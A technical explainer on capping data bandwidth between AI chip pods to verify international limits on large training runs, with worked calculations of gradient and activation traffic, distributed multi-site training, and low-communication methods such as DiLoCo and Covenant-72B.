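# Limiting data transfer between AI computing clusters to prevent joint training runs

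## What a bandwidth cap between AI clusters is meant to do

A bandwidth cap between AI clusters limits how much data groups of AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, can exchange per second. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of these chips at once, and the chips have to exchange data throughout the run. Running a finished model takes much less traffic between groups, since a group receives questions and sends back answers. A cap set between those two levels would let each group keep answering questions but make it very slow to train a large model across several groups. Much of the literature uses the term "interconnect limit", after the links (the interconnect) that carry data between chips.

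The idea of a bandwidth cap is part of a wider search for AI rules that rival states could check. Suppose two governments agree that neither will train a model above a certain size. Each will want evidence about the other's data centres, but neither will want foreign inspectors reading its code, models or users' messages. To check a cap, inspectors need to know how the chips connect and how much data leaves each group of chips, but not what the data contains. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, five of which include restrictions on bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link).

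### Chips, nodes, pods and sites

AI chips sit in nested groups, and the links get slower at each step outward. The smallest group, the node, is a single server or tightly built unit. A typical server holds eight chips, while Nvidia's rack-scale systems join 72. Each chip in the GB300 NVL72 rack needs 18 ports of 400 Gb/s, according to The Executive Brief's *Delos Data’s Dan Daly tackles rack-scale networking with 36 OSFP ports*, which summarises reporting by The Register. That makes 7.2 Tb/s per chip. Copper wiring limits the size of these units. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains that a passive copper cable reaches only about a metre at the newest signalling rates, which limits the fast-linked group to a single rack of roughly 72 to 144 chips.

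Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* gives speeds of 100 to 800 Gb/s for links between racks, with 1.6 Tb/s links arriving during 2026. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* reports that link speeds double roughly every two years. A chip with one 800 Gb/s port to the outside has about a ninth as much bandwidth out of the rack as within it.

In large clusters, data transfer slows down again between more distant chips. Connecting all the chips at full speed would cost too much in switches and optics, so operators build "islands" with full speed inside and slower links between them. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes a Meta design for up to 32,000 chips with eight islands, where the links between islands are seven times slower than the links inside. A building usually holds one or more islands. In 2024, a cluster of 100,000 H100s was generally spread across a whole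 campus, because no single building could supply the roughly 150 MW it draws.

Engineers use "pod" loosely, for a rack of 72 chips or for an island of 24,576 chips. In a bandwidth cap, a pod is any group of fast-linked chips that the rule treats as one unit. A site is one physical location with one or more pods.

### What the chips exchange

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Training adjusts the parameters in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and compute a gradient, which is the list of corrections to the parameters. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so it takes up about as much space as the model, or roughly 810 GB for Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per entry. Pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy phase, repeats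 these steps over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Inference only runs the finished model, which takes in tokens and produces more of them without any change to its parameters.

A model of that size does not fit on one chip, and one chip could not train it in a lifetime anyway. Developers split the work in four main ways, usually several at once:

- In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different data. After each step the copies combine their gradients, so that all of them make the same correction.
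- In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results, the activations, to the group with the next layers.
- Tensor parallelism splits every single layer over several chips, which then have to combine partial results several times per layer.
- Expert parallelism suits models with many sub-networks ("experts"), of which each token uses only a few. The experts sit on different chips, and each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts.

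The heaviest traffic goes on the fastest links. Patel and Nishball describe tensor parallelism inside each server, pipeline parallelism between servers in the same island, and data parallelism between islands. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) applies the same principle to an inference rack, with tensor parallelism inside each tray of four chips and expert parallelism across the rack's 18 trays.

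The data that crosses a pod's boundary during joint training is mostly gradients or activations. Patel and Nishball rank gradients as the smaller of the two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a worked example for Llama in which activations are smaller. Gradient traffic grows with the size of the model and activation traffic with the number of tokens processed, so the ranking depends on the set-up, and a cap has to be low enough to restrict both.

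Inference, unlike training, does not require copies of the model to exchange data. Each copy answers its own requests, so an operator can restrict the links between copies and still serve users, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) point out in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

### Where the limit applies

A bandwidth cap assigns every covered chip to one pod and limits how much data can cross each pod's boundary in each direction over a stated period, by any route. The cap covers every route because a large cluster has several networks. Besides the fast network that joins the chips, it has a "front-end" network for loading data, and Patel and Nishball report that one major firm trains across islands of chips over the front-end network because it costs less. A cap on the fast network alone would not limit such a run.

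The cap restricts nothing inside a pod. The pod's links can run at any speed, and its chips can do any kind of work, including training runs that fit within that one pod.

Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with pods of 128 chips, with bandwidth of 400 Gb/s or more inside the pod and 1 Mb/s in each direction to the outside. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, treats a rack of 72 chips as the pod and allows 1 Gb/s, averaged over 60 seconds, which is about 1,800 times as much bandwidth per chip. The design assumes newer chips that process far more tokens, and it leaves room for requests with many images. It also adds a router that sends each request to a random pod, which makes it hard to deliberately send data from one pod to another.

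Four other measures resemble a cap:

- A limit on the number of chips restricts how much computing power an owner has, whereas a cap restricts how much of that power can work on one model.
- A limit on the speed of one chip's links, of the kind found in export controls, applies to each chip as sold and slows traffic inside a pod as well as between pods.
- A limit on data leaving a building protects a model's parameters from theft, and it has to be stricter, since a transfer time of ten hours might deter joint training but would hardly trouble a thief.
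- A network tap copies the traffic itself so that a verifier (the party that checks a claim) can examine the content, whereas a cap requires only a count of bytes.

One company may own two buildings on a campus, a few hundred metres apart and joined by optical cable. If each building holds its own pods, a cap between pods applies to that cable. Under a cap between sites, the campus counts as one site, so the cable is exempt and 100,000 chips can train together. Patel and Nishball calculate that 100,000 H100s could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in four days, so a cap between sites achieves little without a limit on how many chips one site may hold.

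A customer can't get around the cap by renting chips from two cloud providers if both keep their chips in capped pods. The cap attaches to the hardware, so neither provider has to know what the customer rents elsewhere. Adding an unrestricted server between the pods would not help either. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator has such a server, holding the central copy of the model, but each pod's own link still limits the speed of training. If only one provider applies the cap, the customer can train on the other's chips. Lucid Computing's design would also disrupt honest customers who rent chips for experiments or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), because it allows pods to do only inference and moves web searches and code execution outside them.

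The last case, a pod with one hour of fast transfer every two days, is the hardest of the three. Loading Llama into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that opens the fast link periodically, for instance once every 48 hours. They leave the details open, but an hour would be far too long. At 400 Gb/s the model loads in about 16 seconds, while a full hour moves 180 TB, more than 8,000 times what the pod could send at 1 Mb/s over the whole two days. Pods whose windows coincided could also train together normally for that hour. Given enough links between them, the run would take at most about 48 times as long as normal, which is less than the roughly 100-fold slowdown Scher and Thiergart are aiming for.

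Such a pod meets the definition only if transfers during the window count towards the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest similar remedies, including a check on total volume over time and a trusted server that inspects a model's parameters before they enter the pod. They also note that loading a model only brings data in, while training sends data both ways, so allowing only incoming data during the window would close much of the gap.

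### From fixed sets to prototypes

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, introduced the idea in January 2024 as a "fixed set", a small group of chips built to link at high speed only with one another. The limit would be built in at the factory. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved the limit into the networking equipment in a report dated November 2024 and posted to the preprint server arXiv in June 2025. Their version works on chips already in use, and operators can adjust it when the rules or the models change. However, inspectors need physical access to the data centres, and a state that abandons the agreement can undo the limit quickly.

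Prototypes appeared in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose project Scher supervised, published theirs in July. They ran training and inference on four chips in two servers and used software to measure the traffic between the servers. They say the operator could trivially falsify these measurements. They also report that Amodo Design built a limiter for single trays of chips at the same time, using data processing units (programmable processors that handle network traffic). Lucid Computing has published only a design so far, but plans to build a first version and let testers try to defeat it.

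### The case in six premises

The argument for a cap needs all six of the following to hold.

1. The prohibited run is too large for one pod to finish in an acceptable time. Lucid Computing's figures put a run of 10^27 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) at about 110 years on a single 72-chip rack. The margin depends heavily on where the prohibition starts. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Patel and Nishball's estimate, and at the same rate one rack would get through that in a little over two years.

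2. Pods that train a model together must exchange a great deal of data. For ordinary training of Llama, Scher and Thiergart calculate 131 GB/s in each direction for every pod of 128 chips. Newer methods such as DiLoCo, in which each pod trains alone for many steps before sharing its net change to the model, need far less.

3. Permitted work needs much less than that. The same pod would receive about 85 KB/s of text during inference, roughly 1.5 million times less than the gradient traffic. This is a paper estimate, extrapolated from a 16-chip set-up, and Scher and Thiergart name the extrapolation as a major source of error.

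4. Operators can install a limit between those two levels, and inspectors can check it. Scher and Thiergart rely on special switches, security cameras and inspections. They worry about hidden devices, since a radio link no faster than a 5G phone's could be enough for some forms of joint training, and they suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals.

5. The slowdown is too costly to overcome by waiting or by buying more chips. A factor of 100 turns a three-month run into one of 25 years. Lucid Computing claims a factor of at least 350 for a model ten times the size of today's largest, but that number comes from an analysis that the company had an AI system produce, and no one has yet tested it on hardware.

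6. The cap covers all the chips that matter. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to break an agreement must be under control, and they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) draws a similar line: monitors will very likely know about large clusters, but may miss small secret ones.

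Pod size creates a tension between the first and third premises, because larger pods make inference on large models more efficient but also let a single pod do more training by itself. Hardware is moving towards larger pods. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* describes optical links that would extend pods beyond 1,152 chips. If those chips were only as fast as the ones in Lucid Computing's rack, 1,152 of them would finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in about seven years and a 10^26 FLOP run in about eight months. A rule could still hold pods at 72 or 128 chips, but inference would then be slower or more expensive for operators.

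Another objection applies even if all six premises are true. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only coarse properties, such as the share of computing that goes to training rather than inference, reveals too little about compliance to guard against covert AI development. This objection is weaker when a cap enforces a treaty whose only rule concerns large pretraining runs. It seems right for rules about which models may run or what they may do, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves say that a cap cannot distinguish inference on one model from inference on another.

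## How much data ordinary training sends between sites

In ordinary data-parallel training, the bandwidth that each group of chips needs depends on three numbers: the number of parameters N, the bytes b for each entry of the gradient, and the length of a step in seconds, t. Once per step the group's full gradient of N × b bytes goes out and the combined gradient comes back, so each group needs an average of

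N × b / t bytes per second

in each direction.

A training step for Llama 3.1 405B takes 6.2 seconds when each copy of the model runs on one pod of 128 H100s. Scher and Thiergart divide the 810 GB gradient by that time to get a transfer rate of 131 GB/s in each direction, a little over 1 Tb/s. The training text adds only about 45 KB/s.

Divided among the pod's 128 chips, 131 GB/s is about 1 GB/s per chip, or 2% of a 400 Gb/s port's capacity. Ordinary data-centre networks have far more bandwidth than data parallelism needs, so a cap slows this kind of training only if it is set well below the speed of standard equipment.

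The calculation assumes a central server that adds up the gradients and returns the average. Each pod sends one gradient and receives one, but the server handles every pod's traffic at once, which for 128 pods is around 17 TB/s each way. In practice, developers usually have the chips add the gradients among themselves, in an operation called all-reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) derive the minimum traffic for it in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. If M groups each hold one number and all need the sum, at least M − 1 messages have to pass before any group can have the total, and the other M − 1 groups then need at least one more message each. That makes 2(M − 1) messages, or 2(M − 1)/M per group. With two groups this is exactly one gradient each way per step, and with 128 groups it is almost two, or about 260 GB/s for Llama. A cap has to stop the arrangement that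 needs the least traffic per pod, so 131 GB/s is the right figure to plan with.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin do the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its gradient is 1.342 TB, so with an assumed step of 10 seconds, each group needs 134 GB/s each way. They report the two directions combined, as 2.6 × 10^11 bytes per second. The result is close to the Llama figure partly by luck, because they intend the 10 seconds only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

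It is not all luck, though. A larger model has a larger gradient, but each step also takes longer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count six FLOP per parameter for every token of training, so a pod that runs at F FLOP per second and processes T tokens per step takes 6 × N × T / F seconds. Put that in place of t, and N cancels out:

required bandwidth = b × F / (6 × T).

A Llama pod processes 131,072 tokens per step at about 5 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so it again needs roughly 131 GB/s. Faster chips raise the required bandwidth, and so does a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. DeepSeek's model uses about one parameter in 18 for each token, so for the same amount of computation it produces about 18 times as much gradient traffic as a model that uses all its parameters.

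A developer can reduce the bandwidth needed by raising T, the number of tokens each pod processes between exchanges. The critical batch size limits how far T can usefully rise. A larger batch (the tokens that all the pods together process in one step) gives a more precise gradient, but past a certain size the extra precision helps little. In the model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, a step with batch size B achieves 1 / (1 + B_crit / B) of the best possible improvement, where B_crit is the critical size. A batch at the critical size achieves half of that improvement. A batch ten times larger achieves 91%, so it uses ten times as much computation for less than twice the progress.

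### How much a cap slows training

Under a cap of C bytes per second, each exchange takes at least N × b / C seconds. If the chips can compute while the data moves, a step lasts as long as the slower of the two activities, and the slowdown is

max(1, required bandwidth / cap).

If computation has to stop during the exchange, the two times add up and the slowdown is 1 + required bandwidth / cap.

Ordinary training falls between these cases. The gradient for the model's last layers is ready first, so a pod can start sending it while the chips are still working backwards through the earlier layers. However, the next step can't begin until the combined gradient has arrived. For a cap the difference hardly matters. The two formulas are furthest apart when the required bandwidth equals the cap, where one gives no slowdown and the other a factor of two, and they converge as the cap tightens. For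 Llama on 128 pods of 128 chips they give:

| Cap per pod, each way | Time to send one gradient | Slowdown with full overlap | Slowdown with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Tb/s | 6.5 seconds | 1.05 | 2.05 |
| 100 Gb/s | 65 seconds | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 Gb/s | 11 minutes | 105 | 106 |
| 1 Gb/s | 1.8 hours | about 1,050 | about 1,050 |
| 1 Mb/s | 75 days | about 1 million | about 1 million |

No developer would accept the slowdowns in the last two rows, because a single pod working alone could process the whole batch in 128 × 6.2 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Under a cap below roughly 8 Gb/s, exchanging one gradient takes longer than that, so training on one pod is faster than training across all of them. The real slowdown for this kind of training therefore cannot exceed a factor equal to the number of pods. A cap of 1 Mb/s slows ordinary data parallelism no more than a cap of 8 Gb/s does,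 but it provides a margin against methods that send less data.

Extra pods don't help a developer who relies on data parallelism alone, because each pod still has to move a full gradient through its own link at every step. Adding pods shortens the computation but not the transfer time.

### Splitting the model between pods

With pipeline parallelism, pods send each other activations instead of full gradients. Between layers, each token is represented by d numbers, where d is the width of the model. At b bytes per number, a pod therefore sends d × b bytes per token to the next pod. Training then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, and the pods send the same amount of data in the other direction.

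Llama has a width of 16,384, so at two bytes per number, each token adds about 33 KB of traffic in each direction. The full run processes about 16.8 million tokens every 6.2 seconds. If all of them passed through one long pipeline, each boundary would carry 89 GB/s each way. A pod in the middle has two boundaries, so it would need 177 GB/s, compared with 131 GB/s for data parallelism.

For a pod in the middle of a pipeline, activations and gradients require equal data transfer when each pipeline processes N / (2 × d) tokens per step, or about 12 million for Llama. With fewer tokens, activations require less data transfer than gradients.

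A developer can exploit this by combining the two methods, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that a mixture generally needs less bandwidth than any single method. Take the same 128 pods and arrange them as 16 copies of the model, each spread over eight pods:

- Each pod now holds an eighth of the parameters, so it exchanges 101 GB of gradients per step.
- Each copy processes a sixteenth of the batch, so a middle pod exchanges 69 GB of activations.

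The total is 170 GB per step, or about 27 GB/s, which is a fifth of what data parallelism alone needs. A cap based only on data parallelism will be about five times too high.

The mixture also makes extra pods useful again. With four times as many pods, in 32 copies of 16 pods each, every pod would exchange about 85 GB per step, half as much as before. If the cap is what limits the run's speed, four times the chips would then make it twice as fast. Buying more hardware is an expensive way around a cap, but it works up to a point set by the number of layers.

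Scher and Thiergart test their suggested cap of 1 Mb/s against pipeline parallelism. They imagine a developer who claims to be serving users with 128 pods but is secretly training a model 128 times as deep as Llama. To save bandwidth, the developer has kept the model's width to 5,000. The cap lets 12.5 tokens per second through. Even if the developer could compress the activations 100-fold, the run would process tokens about 2,000 times more slowly than Llama's training did. This figure leaves out the return traffic of the backward pass, which would halve the speed in the middle pods.

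This margin will shrink as models grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fit a rule to published training runs in which the number of layers rises with N^0.27. If the rest of the growth goes into width, width rises with about N^0.37, so a model ten times larger sends only 2.3 times as much data per token but needs ten times the computation. They caution that the fit may be only a rule of thumb. If it holds, a cap that comfortably blocks pipeline parallelism today will have to be lowered later.

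The other two ways of splitting a model are much less of a threat because they move far more data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas imply that, for a 100-layer model, splitting every layer between two pods (tensor parallelism) moves about 200 times as much data as cutting the model into two halves. Placing the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different pods moves about 50 times as much. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training across clusters, likewise finds that developers mainly use data and pipeline parallelism because tensor parallelism takes too much communication.

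### Why delay matters less than bandwidth

A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre. How much this latency slows training depends on how often the chips have to wait for one another.

Two sites that use data parallelism wait once per step. If they are 1,000 km apart, the distance adds 5 milliseconds to each wait, which is less than 0.1% of a 6.2-second step.

A pipeline is more sensitive to delay, because the last pod is idle until the first results have passed through all the others. Developers reduce the idle time by splitting the batch into microbatches, which follow one another through the pods. With P pods in a row and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each pod idle for (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m) of the time. For eight pods, that is 47% with eight microbatches and 10% with 64, and better schedules remove nearly all of it. Placing the eight pods in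 a line, each 1,000 km from the next, adds about 70 milliseconds per step, because the first microbatch has to travel out and the last corrections have to travel back. That is about 1% of Llama's step time, provided there are enough microbatches to keep the pods busy in the meantime.

Distance slows tensor parallelism the most. The pods have to exchange partial results at every layer, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, and each exchange has to finish before the next calculation can start. With 100 layers and two pods 1,000 km apart, every microbatch spends a second waiting.

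Latency is in one respect harder for a developer to overcome than limited bandwidth, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out, because adding cables and chips increases bandwidth but does not make signals travel faster. On the networks inside today's clusters, where delays are measured in millionths of a second, they estimate that latency rules out a three-month run only above about 10^31 FLOP. Limited bandwidth starts to leave chips idle in much smaller runs, at about 10^28 FLOP.

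### Training across distant sites

Distance adds delay, but it does not have to reduce the amount of data a link carries per second. Dong and colleagues report that bandwidth between distant clusters can fall to a few hundred Mb/s. At 500 Mb/s, one exchange of Llama's gradient would take 3.6 hours. Bandwidth falls this low because long-distance capacity is expensive, and a company can solve that by paying for its own fibre.

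NVIDIA has run training of its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 this way. It first used 3,072 chips in one data centre, then about 1,500 chips in each of two data centres roughly 1,000 km apart. The split run was over 96% as fast as the single-site run. This is a vendor's account of its own products, and the test used far fewer chips than the largest models do, but the result fits the arithmetic above. NVIDIA now sells network equipment for this purpose as Spectrum-XGS Ethernet. Its *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) presents the equipment as a way to run distant buildings as one system once a training programme outgrows a single data centre.

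Microsoft has built such a network at much larger scale. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a direct connection between two of its "Fairwater" data centres, the second of which opened in Atlanta in October 2025, and says it is for training new models. The sites are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year, and explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any one facility. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, Microsoft manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

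Google appears to have done this earlier, over shorter distances. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though the number of sites and the distances are unclear. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) says that Google used data parallelism to split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby buildings.

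In that study, Sevilla and Troynikov of the research organisation Epoch AI explore how far the approach could go by planning a training run that draws 10 GW, more than any power plant in the United States could supply. The run would use about 3.7 million chips in 23 data centres across the eastern United States, each next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the sites. Training a model of 72 trillion parameters for 100 days would take 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

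Each step processes 1.1 billion tokens and takes 4.8 seconds, and the run needs about 1.8 million steps. The target is for the exchange between sites to take less than 5% of the computing time, even if none of it overlaps with computation. At two bytes per entry, the gradient is 144 TB. Sending it over links of 6 Pb/s (6,000 Tb/s) between neighbouring sites takes about 190 milliseconds, and the trip around the network adds 24 milliseconds. The exchanges would therefore lengthen the run by at most five days.

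A link of 6 Pb/s has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it costs little compared with the rest of the plan. The authors estimate that the network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion, and the chips about $150 billion. The plan also includes much more bandwidth than it strictly needs. By the formula N × b / t, links of about 240 Tb/s would be enough if the exchange overlapped fully with computation.

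The weakest assumption is the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolates the 1.1 billion tokens from research on smaller runs, but the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3 was 63 million tokens. With 63 million tokens per batch, a step would last less than 0.3 seconds, and exchanges of 0.2 seconds would make the run up to 80% longer, though that delay would not stop a determined developer. Batch size also explains much of the apparent conflict with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, whose threshold of 10^28 FLOP is only a fifth of the size of this run. They usually assume a batch of 4 million tokens, and in their formula the threshold rises with the square of the batch size.

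Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to avoid this arrangement if they can. Long links add points of failure and make the software more complex, and fibre that crosses state lines needs many permits. A single campus can also run any future training method that needs more communication. They expect developers to build individual sites of up to about 1 GW, and to spread a run over several sites mainly when it needs more than 10 GW.

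Over the ordinary internet, a 10 Gb/s business connection with a delay of 100 milliseconds could exchange a model's gradient in under a second only if the model had no more than about 560 million parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) finds that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power of the leading models, even with methods that reduce communication. It also notes that a few large data centres joined by their own fibre are about as easy to track as one big site.

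The distance between sites therefore does nothing to limit joint training, and adding delay would do very little. Some proposals would restrict latency as well as bandwidth, but delaying every exchange by a full second would add only 21 days to Epoch AI's 100-day run.

Even a loose bandwidth cap would stop the 23 sites from working together. If each link carried only 10 Tb/s, an exchange would take nearly two minutes, long enough for an average site to process the whole batch alone. But each site could still train by itself, and in 100 days an average site would perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 100 times the estimated total for GPT-4.

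## Training methods that need less communication

A developer whose pods can't exchange gradients fast enough can change the training method instead of the network. Researchers have published two main ways of doing this. Groups of chips can share their updates only once every H steps, and they can compress each update to 1/c of its usual size. The average bandwidth that each group needs in each direction then falls to

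N × b / (t × H × c) bytes per second,

where N is still the number of parameters, b the bytes per entry and t the length of a step. With H = 100 and c = 4, a pod training Llama 3.1 405B would need about 330 MB/s instead of 131 GB/s.

Sharing updates less frequently works better than making the batch larger. Both reduce the number of exchanges, but past the critical batch size, extra tokens in a batch add little. A group that shares every H steps still takes H separate steps between exchanges, and each one improves its copy of the model. However, the groups' copies drift apart between exchanges, and compression discards part of each update. Only experiments can show how large H and the compression factor c can get before the run wastes too much computation.

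### One round of DiLoCo

DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication) is a 2023 method from Google DeepMind, and most later work builds on it. One round has five stages:

1. Every group starts from the same parameters, θ, and has its own share of the training data.
2. Each group trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. These are the inner steps. Group m ends up with its own parameters, θ_m.
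3. Each group calculates its net change, Δ_m = θ − θ_m, and shares it. The net change has one entry per parameter, so it is as large as a gradient.
4. The M groups average their net changes: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. Every group returns to θ and applies the same outer update, which treats Δ as if it were a gradient.

The simplest outer update subtracts Δ from θ, which makes the new model the average of all the copies. DiLoCo also uses momentum, so each outer update carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes using momentum as a great improvement over plain averaging.

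A model with a single parameter, x, shows why drift is harmful. Suppose the error on group A's data is x² and the error on group B's data is 9(x − 10)². The total error is lowest at x = 9, where it is 90. If the groups average their gradients at every step, x converges to 9. If each group instead trains alone until its own error is lowest, A ends at 0 and B at 10. Their average is 5, where the total error is 250, and further rounds don't help because each one ends at 5 again.

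In real training the groups draw on the same mixture of text, so their updates differ much less than this. But the copies move a little further apart with each inner step, so the problem grows with H.

Using more groups also causes problems. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the net changes different groups make to the model are almost at right angles. If each of M groups makes a change of length R, the average change has a length of only about R / √M, so with 16 groups it is about a quarter as long as each group's own change. They correct for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. This restores the size of the update, but the groups' changes still have little direction in common.

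### From DiLoCo to Decoupled DiLoCo

The first experiments were small. Dong and colleagues list the largest DiLoCo model of 2023 at 400 million parameters, trained on eight groups of 16 chips with H = 500. In 2024, OpenDiLoCo sent its updates as 16-bit numbers. Later that year, INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained on a trillion tokens with H = 100 and 8-bit updates, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s that communicated over the internet. The groups computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, so the chips were computing 82% of the time.

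INTELLECT-1's chips sat idle during each exchange because DiLoCo sends the whole update in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times. Each fragment still crosses the network once every H steps, so the total data sent stays the same, but the peak transfer rate is much lower. The groups also continue training while a fragment is in transit, and merge the result a few steps later. According to Douillard, Rush and colleagues, short delays hardly affect the quality of the model.

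*Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* (Charles and others, 2025) examined how the method behaves as models grow. Douillard, Rush and colleagues, who include Charles, say their results follow the same pattern, in which quality improves predictably with larger models, larger batches and more data.

Decoupled DiLoCo, their 2026 version, lets groups train without waiting for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, merges them and sends back the result. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more tokens. In the experiments, H was 24 and the model had 24 fragments, so each group sent and received one fragment at every step.

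The team compared eight such groups with ordinary data parallelism. The scores are average percentages on standard tests:

| Model size | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

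Decoupled DiLoCo does not score clearly worse than ordinary training on text tests at the two larger model sizes. It scores slightly lower on image tests at each size, by up to two points. Longer training seems to help. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored higher on both kinds of test with Decoupled DiLoCo than with ordinary training.

The small model's text score was the same with 16 groups as with eight, but its image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. With plain averaging instead of the corrected merge, the image score fell to 28.2. The team calls the loss at 16 groups slight and expects larger models and more data to reduce it, but did not test more than 16 groups.

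Compressing the updates from 16 bits per entry to four raised the model's error on held-out text by 0.09%. Compressing them to two bits raised it by 32%, and to one bit by 83%.

A blog post about *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) puts the bandwidth needed for eight data centres at 198 Gb/s for ordinary training and 0.84 Gb/s for the new method. These figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, and the lower one includes 4-bit compression. The lower figure looks too low, because a full exchange between eight sites moves 140 Gb per site in each direction, and dividing that by H = 24 and c = 4 gives about 1.5 Gb/s. The simulation seems to allow each fragment two steps to arrive without accounting for the two fragments that then share the link. Even at 1.5 Gb/s, the reduction is more than a hundredfold.

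Douillard, Rush and colleagues also ran a real long-distance test, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups in four regions of the United States, on links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Training ran about as fast as with the same method in a single data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. They call the second comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning ordinary training between distant sites would reserve far more bandwidth. The first comparison is more useful here, since it shows that a few Gb/s per group was enough to keep the chips busy.

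Google has a reason to develop the method even where bandwidth is plentiful. In ordinary training, one failed chip can halt the whole run, and failures become routine at large scale. Google simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. Ordinary training, with software that works around failed chips, did useful work 58% of the time, while training split into eight decoupled groups did so 88% of the time. Developers are therefore likely to keep improving low-communication training whether or not anyone imposes a cap.

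### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind over the internet, which trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each round. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a validator program tested the updates so that faulty or dishonest ones could be left out.

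The groups exchanged updates every 30 steps, which is fairly often by DiLoCo's standards. Most of the saving came from compression:

- Each group divides its net change into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends only the 64 largest in each block.
- It sends each of those as a 2-bit value, with another 12 bits to mark its position.
- It stores everything it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's net change. This is error feedback, and it means that small corrections can build up until they are large enough to send.

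That works out to 0.22 bits per parameter. Lidin and colleagues report more than 146-fold compression, which matches a starting point of 32 bits per entry. The calculations above use 16-bit entries, so c is about 73. With H = 30, each group's upload is about 2,200 times smaller than in ordinary training.

Google's 2-bit test failed badly, but Covenant-72B's run worked while sending only one entry in 64, at two bits each. Error feedback most likely explains the difference. Covenant-72B's groups recorded their rounding errors and corrected them later, while Google's team rounded every entry coarsely.

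Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds for the exchange, so the chips were computing for 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, was 82%. Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up per node, but at those speeds the exchange would take longer than 70 seconds. Uploading one 2 GB compressed update would take 145 seconds, and downloading the updates of up to 19 other groups would take up to about ten minutes. The paper's timings for a smaller model are also too short for the reported speeds. Both sets of timings are roughly consistent with the speed limits if those applied to each chip, which would give a group of eight up to 4 Gb/s for downloads.

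The average rates are less uncertain, because they depend only on the amount of data and the length of a round. Each group uploaded at about 12.5 Mb/s on average and downloaded at up to 240 Mb/s.

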